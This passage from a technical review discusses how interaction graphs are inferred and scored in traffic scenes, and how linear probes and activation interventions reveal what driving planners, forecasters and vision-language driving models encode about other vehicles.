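A graph is harder to misuse in this way because it holds little information. Five objects have 20 possible edges, so with two edge types the graph contains at most 20 bits, far too few to store five long trajectories. Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka suggest that such discrete codes may reduce the problem, but they did not test this. The decoder can still make forecasts without using the graph, as Kipf and colleagues often found when their learning rate was too high. A tester can check for this by changing one edge and seeing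 whether the forecast changes.

### A merge that changes the graph

Neural Relational Inference and Grounded Relational Inference both assume that the graph stays the same throughout a scene. In traffic it can change within seconds. Suppose car B is following car A when car M joins from a ramp and ends up between them. The simulator's rules produce these edges:

- In seconds 1 to 4, A influences B, and M reacts to nobody.
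- In seconds 5 and 6, M moves over. A influences B and M, and M influences B.
- In seconds 7 to 10, A influences M, and M influences B.

Six possible edges over ten seconds give 60 yes-or-no answers to score. The tester can compare each answer with the true graph for that second, or with one fixed graph containing every edge that was real at any time.

| Graph that the model outputs | Scored second by second | Scored against the fixed graph |
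| --- | --- | --- |
| The true graph at every second | 100% | 80% |
| All three edges throughout | 80% | 100% |
| Only A influences B, throughout | 73% | 67% |
| No edges | 70% | 50% |

Scoring against the fixed graph reverses the order of the first two models because it penalises the one that correctly detects when B stops reacting to A and starts reacting to M. Scoring each second separately avoids this, but a model that outputs only one graph for the whole scene can then score at most 80%.

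Even second-by-second accuracy can hide the most important mistake. A model that detects M's influence on B two seconds late, missing the time when B has to make room, still scores 97% if it gets everything else right.

Kipf and colleagues recognised the problem and reran their encoder at every time step on recordings of people walking, which made the predictions more accurate. But they had trained the model with fixed graphs. *Roto-translated Local Coordinate Frames For Interacting Dynamical Systems* describes a later version in which the decoder also receives a separate graph for each time step during training.

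### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Structural Inference under Hidden Agents* (Gong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses Neural Relational Inference as part of a method for scenes in which some agents are invisible. Hidden agents matter in traffic because two cars that brake for the same hidden pedestrian can look as if one were reacting to the other. The method guesses the hidden agents' paths, infers a graph, uses the graph to improve the guess and repeats. With one to five hidden agents, it recovered the edges between visible agents more accurately than Neural Relational Inference did from the visible agents alone. But the tests with known graphs still used springs, charges and oscillators rather than traffic.

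*Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) infers a graph from driving data for each of 200 scenarios and tests statistically whether the graph fits that data. This is a weaker check than comparing the graph's edges with those of a known correct graph, because different graphs can fit the same data. For example, an arrow in either direction may explain a correlation between two cars' speeds.

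Teng, Li and Huang (2026), in *CARGO*, address shared causes directly. They train cars to cooperate when merging in a simulator called highway-env, where several vehicles may slow down because of the same congestion ahead. To estimate whether car A influences car B, their method does the following:

1. It infers the shared traffic conditions from recent movements and draws several plausible versions of them.
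2. For each version, a network predicts what B will do next, given what A has just done.
3. The method compares this prediction with the average prediction over all five actions open to A, such as braking or changing lanes.
4. It keeps the edge only if the difference is large and remains so across the plausible versions.

If the network gives car B an 80% chance of braking after car A brakes, but a 40% chance on average over A's possible actions, A appears to influence B, and the graph has an edge from A to B. If the chance is 80% whatever A does, the graph has no such edge, even if both cars always brake together.

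The comparison takes place inside a learned network, so it is only as reliable as that network. Teng and colleagues acknowledge that a causal reading is valid only if the inferred conditions and B's own observations account for everything that affects both cars. They ran controlled tests of graph recovery as well as driving tests. In dense traffic, their system's crash rate was 56% lower than the best competing method's, but the system also included new ways of assigning responsibility for risk and correcting unsafe behaviour, so the lower crash rate does not show that the edges were correct. A more direct check would be to change A's action in the simulator, rerun the scene and see whether B responds.

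## Reading other vehicles from a model's internal activations

Most forecasters and planners output a path, not an interaction graph. A researcher can find out what information these models encode about another vehicle by training a linear probe on their activations, the numbers that make up their internal representations.

### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the probe to study what each layer of a network contributes. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a planner's activations indicate where a nearby car will be in one second. The steps are:

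1. Run the trained planner on many scenes without changing it, and save the vector that represents the car at a chosen layer.
2. Label each vector with the car's true position one second later, for example one of 64 squares of road.
3. Train a classifier that gives each square $l$ the score $w_l \cdot g + b_l$, where $g$ is the saved vector and $w_l$ and $b_l$ are learned. The square with the highest score is the prediction.
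4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new scenes.

The classifier only multiplies and adds. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that a larger probe may learn the task itself. Its accuracy would then reflect its own computation, even if the planner had computed nothing useful.

Even a simple probe can calculate some future positions itself, though. If a car keeps a constant velocity, its future position is its present position plus its velocity multiplied by the time, so a probe that only multiplies and adds could calculate it from the planner's input. Researchers can therefore train a second probe on the raw input and subtract its score from the first probe's. The difference measures how much information the planner has made easier to read.

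The baseline would matter for *Words in Motion*, for example. Taş and Wagner (2024) probed three forecasters and could accurately read whether a road user was fast or slow, speeding up or braking, and turning left or right. But the forecasters receive past speed, acceleration and orientation as input, so some of this information may simply have passed through the first few layers.

High probe accuracy also doesn't show that the planner uses the information, since later layers may give it a weight of zero. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's promise and limitations in language research.

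Researchers can test whether a model uses the information in its activations by changing them and observing the output. Taş and Wagner subtracted the model's activations for slow road users from those for fast ones to find a direction that represents speed. When they added this direction to the activations for a road user, the forecast changed and remained physically plausible. Their test concerned a road user's own motion. Testing whether a planner uses what it encodes about another vehicle requires changing the activations for that vehicle and checking whether the ego vehicle's plan changes.

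### What three driving models encode about their neighbours

Jeon and colleagues ran both kinds of test on three networks:

- a behaviour-cloning planner, which learned to copy recorded drivers
- a reinforcement-learning planner, which learned by trial and error in a simulator
- SMART, a forecaster that predicts many road users at once.

The scenes came from Waymo's recordings, but the simulator could not handle traffic lights or overpasses, so only about 90,000 of more than 400,000 scenes were usable. Jeon and colleagues trained the behaviour-cloning planner on 100 to 80,000 scenes and the reinforcement-learning planner on up to 10,000. With the most data, the reinforcement-learning planner drove much better in new scenes, reaching its goal 99% of the time with a vehicle-collision rate of 2.3%, compared with 59% and 7.3% for behaviour cloning.

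The probes predicted which cell of an 8 by 8 grid a surrounding vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four seconds later. The grid is centred on the ego vehicle and reaches 50 metres in each direction, so each cell is 12.5 metres wide. A cell can fit three lanes, so a car could cut in front of the ego vehicle without changing cells.

For behaviour cloning, the probes' F1 stayed below 10% for surrounding vehicles but exceeded 50% for the ego vehicle's own future. This F1 is averaged over cells, with rare cells counting as much as common ones, which keeps it low. The table shows how many percentage points the activations added to the raw-input probe's F1 for surrounding vehicles.

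| Training scenes | Behaviour cloning, 1 s ahead | Behaviour cloning, 4 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 1 s ahead | Reinforcement learning, 4 s ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 10,000 | 7.0 | 1.9 | 5.6 | −0.8 |
| 80,000 | 6.1 | 1.6 | – | – |

The behaviour-cloning planner's gains grew up to 10,000 scenes and then levelled off, much like its driving performance. They were larger for vehicles going straight than for turning ones. Some of the growth may come from the probes, because Jeon and colleagues also trained them on more data at each step, from 235,000 examples to 140 million for the one-second prediction. A probe that learns weights for 128 activations probably benefits more from the extra data than one that uses a few raw inputs.

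More surprisingly, the reinforcement-learning planner drove best after 10,000 scenes, when its activations were slightly less informative than the raw input about where other vehicles would be in four seconds. Jeon and colleagues suggest that it learned to focus on the near future. At least in this simulator, then, a planner could drive well without a long-range prediction of other vehicles' positions that could be read from its activations.

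SMART's gain at one second was similar to that of the largest behaviour-cloning planner, but SMART did better at longer horizons, with its gain staying level or rising slightly out to four seconds. This makes sense because SMART's task is to predict other road users.

Alain and Bengio found that the classes a network was learning to distinguish became easier to separate at each deeper layer. In the behaviour-cloning planner, the later layer was slightly better than the early one for predicting the ego vehicle's position one second ahead once the training set was large, but slightly worse for surrounding vehicles. The last layers only have to carry information that affects the next action, so losing some information about other vehicles is not in itself a fault.

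#### Distant vehicles and approaching ones

Good average predictions could come mainly from vehicles that don't matter, so Jeon and colleagues tested whether the activations' advantage over the raw input in predicting each vehicle was related to its distance from the ego vehicle one second later. The relationship was weak after 100 training scenes. After 10,000 and 80,000 scenes, the advantage was clearly greater for vehicles that would be close, but among these it applied to vehicles driving away as well as those approaching. More data had helped the planners discount distant traffic but not single out approaching vehicles.

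Distance is only a rough measure of influence. In Halting Car, an outer-lane car can be closer to the follower than the leader is without affecting the follower. A leader that is pulling away may also matter, because it lets the follower speed up. Some of the attention to receding vehicles that looks like a failure here could therefore be appropriate.

Jeon and colleagues also compared the probe's average signal in each grid cell shortly before a crash, $w$, with its average over whole episodes, $a$, using the relative change $(w-a)/a$. An early warning would appear as a strong increase around the other vehicle several seconds before the crash. In the behaviour-cloning planner, the signal was weak and spread out 40, 30 and 20 steps before the crash, and became concentrated near the ego vehicle only in the last 10 steps, or one second. That is too short to stop a car travelling at 15 m/s,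 which takes almost two seconds even with emergency braking at 8 m/s². The reinforcement-learning planner showed a similar pattern, but it crashed too rarely to fill much of the map.

This fits the idea that the planners register a dangerous vehicle too late, but proximity is a simpler explanation for part of it. A vehicle about to hit the ego vehicle must be close by in the last second, so its next position is easy to read from almost any representation. Plotting the raw-input probe in the same way would show how much of the late rise comes from the planner. Near misses would also be a useful comparison, because if the signal rose earlier when the planner avoided a crash, its timing would probably matter.

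#### Driving on an empty road

In their removal test, which did not use probes, Jeon and colleagues deleted random vehicles from 10,000 scenes and let the planners drive. With all other traffic gone, both planners left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, although an empty road should be easier. The decline was smaller for planners trained on more data.

They conclude that the planners partly rely on other vehicles in a spurious way. An empty scene may also be unfamiliar to the planners, as it may have been to the forecasters that Roelofs and colleagues tested, because Waymo's recordings contain little driving without other vehicles around.

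The probes gave some idea of how the failure develops. In one scene, the ego vehicle crashed after about 40 steps when driving alone, and from then on the probe could no longer read a plan that led to the goal. With traffic present, the vehicle also crashed, at about step 60, but by step 80 the plan led to the goal again.

### Changing what a planner encodes about one vehicle

To find out whether the plan depends on the encoded predictions, Jeon and colleagues changed the activations for one surrounding vehicle and left the rest of the scene alone. If $g_o$ is the list of 128 numbers that represents vehicle $o$ in an early layer, the new list is

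$$g'_o = g_o + \frac{\alpha}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_l^s .$$

Here $w_l^s$ contains the probe's weights for predicting that a vehicle will be in cell $l$ after $s$ steps. The formula averages these weights over the set of horizons $S$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change.

For example, a vehicle might have just two activations, (1, 0). The probe's weights are (1, 0) for "next lane" and (0, 1) for "directly ahead", so the scores are 1 and 0, and the probe classifies the vehicle as in the next lane. Adding twice the weights for "directly ahead" to the activations gives (1, 2). The scores are now 1 and 2, so the probe classifies the vehicle as directly ahead. The remaining layers then run as usual on the changed activations, and a second probe reads the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

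Jeon and colleagues did this in two tests. In the adaptiveness test, they moved the other vehicle's predicted position onto the ego vehicle's path to see whether the plan would avoid that vehicle. In the recovery test, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to see whether a poor plan would improve. They began with 100 scenes for each model and discarded unsuitable ones, such as those with only one vehicle.

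| Model | Adaptiveness | Recovery | All cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed as intended in just over 60% of cases for every model. This is better evidence than probe accuracy that the models use information about other vehicles, because only the information about one vehicle had changed. The behaviour-cloning planner changed its route in 20 of the 23 adaptiveness cases that called for a route change, but sped up in only 4 of the 15 that called for speeding up. Its plan often stayed the same even when the researchers moved the prediction for the car ahead further down the road.

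Whether some of these cases count as failures depends on what one expects of a good driver. In two of the examples, Jeon and colleagues made the vehicle behind go faster and expected the ego vehicle to speed up, but a careful driver might reasonably not do so. In a scripted scene, the script would determine the correct response.

The recovery results are too few to support a strong conclusion. A model with a true recovery rate of 60% would recover in five cases out of five about 8% of the time, and the other two models recovered in only about half of their cases. Jeon and colleagues also moved vehicles to random cells, which left the plan unchanged in some examples and sent it to the wrong place or made it zigzag in others. A count of how often random changes alter the plan would help, since a large enough disturbance to one vehicle's activations might alter it for no meaningful reason.

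The plans came from a probe and were never executed. Gentle braking at 1 m/s² for four seconds leaves a car 8 metres behind where it would otherwise be, which might keep it in the same 12.5-metre cell and count as no change. The probe could also decode a safer plan when the network's steering and braking outputs have not changed. Letting the planner drive with the altered activations would show whether either problem occurs.

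The intervention is also hard to judge in recorded scenes, because nobody knows which vehicles should affect the plan. It would be easier to judge in Halting Car, where moving the leader's encoded position closer should make the follower brake, and moving an outer-lane car's encoded position should have no effect.

### Agents whose rules are known exactly

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, ran probing and intervention tests on interactions they had specified themselves. Their agents are small random machines that exchange symbols, rather than vehicles. Each agent has a few hidden states. At every step, it receives the other agent's latest symbol, which determines the probabilities of the symbol it emits and the state it moves to.

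An observer sees the symbols but not the hidden states, so the best it can do is keep a belief, which is a probability for each state, and update it by Bayes' rule. If an agent emits the symbol A with probability 0.8 in one state and 0.2 in the other, an observer who began at 50:50 will be at 80:20 after seeing an A. The observer then adjusts the belief again to allow for the agent's possible move to a new state. Ehrlich and colleagues know all the probabilities, so they can calculate the ideal belief at every step and use it as the correct answer for a probe.

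They prove that the observer's beliefs about two agents stay independent if they start out that way, even though the agents keep reacting to each other. The observer can therefore store two short lists instead of one long list of every combination. In the main experiment, one agent has three states. The other has two, and the observer must also track which of two symbols that agent last sent. A combined list needs $3 \times 2 \times 2 - 1 = 11$ numbers, while separate lists need only $(3-1) + (2 \times 2 - 1) = 5$. The saving grows quickly with the number of agents.

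Ehrlich and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next symbols in short sequences, without specifying that there were two agents. Linear probes on its last layer reconstructed the ideal belief about each agent with an $R^2$ of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. In a related experiment with three or more agents, the activations took up about as many dimensions as separate lists would, and far fewer than a combined list would.

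When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, the probes already reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.83 before the transformer had any training. A network with random weights still passes on much of its input, and the probes learned to decode it. An $R^2$ of 0.83 alone therefore does not show that the network has learned a model of both agents.

#### Swapping the belief about one agent

For the steering test, they took the belief about one agent from a different sequence and inserted it into the transformer's last layer, leaving the belief about the other agent in place. Bayes' rule gives the exact prediction for this mixture, so there is a correct answer for the altered network too. The score is

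$$1-\frac{D(p_{\text{edited}}\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})}{D(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\text{target}})},$$

where $D$ measures how far the network's prediction is from the target. A score of 0 means that the change had no useful effect and 1 means that it worked perfectly. In the main experiment, the score was about 0.98. Moving the belief only part of the way produced a prediction in between, as it should.

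This standard is much stricter than the one Jeon and colleagues could apply, since they had to judge whether a plan had changed sensibly. But Ehrlich and colleagues tested a shorter part of the network, because they changed the last layer before the output. Jeon and colleagues changed an early layer and let the effect pass through the rest of the planner.

In the steering test, Ehrlich and colleagues also found a problem with using a probe's weights to change activations, which is that their probes sometimes relied on directions that reflected the belief but had little effect on the output. Suppose a network stores a quantity $b$ in the first of two numbers, and an unrelated signal $n$ affects both, so that the activations are $(b+n,\ n)$. The best probe for $b$ subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Adding these weights to the activations also changes the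 second number, which later layers may treat as a change in $n$. Adding (1, 0) changes only $b$.

Ehrlich and colleagues avoided this by fitting how the activations change with the belief, instead of how to read the belief from the activations. Jeon and colleagues added the probe's weights directly to the activations. Some of their plans may therefore have stayed the same even though the planner depends on the vehicle, because the intervention missed the direction the planner uses.

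The better method did not always work either. With another type of agent, its scores ranged from 0.90 down to −0.41. The negative score means that one change moved the prediction away from the target, and Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why.

When the researchers hid one agent's symbols, the ideal beliefs no longer separated, and an observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8. A driving model that cannot see one of two interacting vehicles may likewise lack separate representations of them. The researchers also proved that any pair of sequences can be described as two agents reacting to each other, so finding separate representations of two cars would not show that the cars had interacted.

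### Vision-language driving models

Some newer driving models work from camera images and can answer questions in words. Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, tested six small ones with pairs of CARLA images that were identical except for one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present. A probe that could tell the images apart therefore had to be using that detail.

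The probes could easily detect a pedestrian up to 20 metres away, and less easily beyond that. They mostly failed to detect which way a pedestrian was walking, which could matter a great deal to a driver. The results were not noticeably better for a model fine-tuned for driving.

In some cases a model gave the wrong answer even though its activations contained the right information. When a truck stood 5 metres ahead with one indicator flashing, a probe on the last layer of InternVL3.5 identified which indicator it was almost perfectly, but the model's own answers were close to chance. Theodoridis and colleagues call this a cognitive failure. In a perceptual failure, the probe cannot recover the information either.

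The researchers also used the probes' weights to change the activations. After they added the direction for "no person" to one model's activations, its description of the road no longer mentioned the person crossing it. Probes trained to detect pedestrians in simulated CARLA images were also right about 82% to 98% of the time on real photographs from nuScenes, depending on the model. This suggests that the probes had learned more than quirks of the simulator, at least for the presence of pedestrians.

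#### The speed of another car

A single image shows little about motion. In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) gave vision-language models five successive nuScenes images. They probed for the speed of the ego vehicle and the speed of another vehicle marked with a green box. Each speed fell into one of three classes (stopped, slow or moderate), so guessing would score about 33%. For six models, they compared the activations after a question about the ego vehicle's speed with those after a question about the marked vehicle.

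| Question to the model | Ego vehicle's speed, median F1 | Marked vehicle's speed, median F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How fast is the ego vehicle? | 76.3% | 52.5% |
| How fast is the marked vehicle? | 68.3% | 39.2% |

The other vehicle's speed was easier to read from the models' activations after a question about the ego vehicle than after a question about the other vehicle itself. Winter and colleagues take this as a sign that the models organise motion mainly around the ego vehicle.

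This may simply be because cars in the same traffic often move at similar speeds, so a probe that can read the ego vehicle's speed can make a fair guess at the other's. The question about the marked vehicle also asked for its type, and the activations at the end of the question may have related more to that part of the answer. A simulator could rule out the first explanation by giving the two vehicles unrelated speeds.

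The models' answers suggest that they confuse the marked vehicle's speed with the ego vehicle's. When Winter and colleagues included the ego vehicle's speed in the question, the models' estimates for the marked vehicle had a median correlation of 0.84 with the ego vehicle's speed and only 0.34 with the marked vehicle's own speed.

Fine-tuning one general-purpose model on the task raised the probe score for the marked vehicle's speed from 41.1% to 69.9%, and the score of the model's answers from 30.5% to 71.0%. Before fine-tuning, Alpamayo-1.5, a model built for driving, had a probe score of 60.7%, but its answers scored 29.7%, no better than guessing. The part of Alpamayo-1.5 that chooses a path does not depend on those answers and has access to the model's full internal context. It could therefore be using the other vehicle's speed even when the model's answer is wrong, or not using it even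 though a probe can read it.
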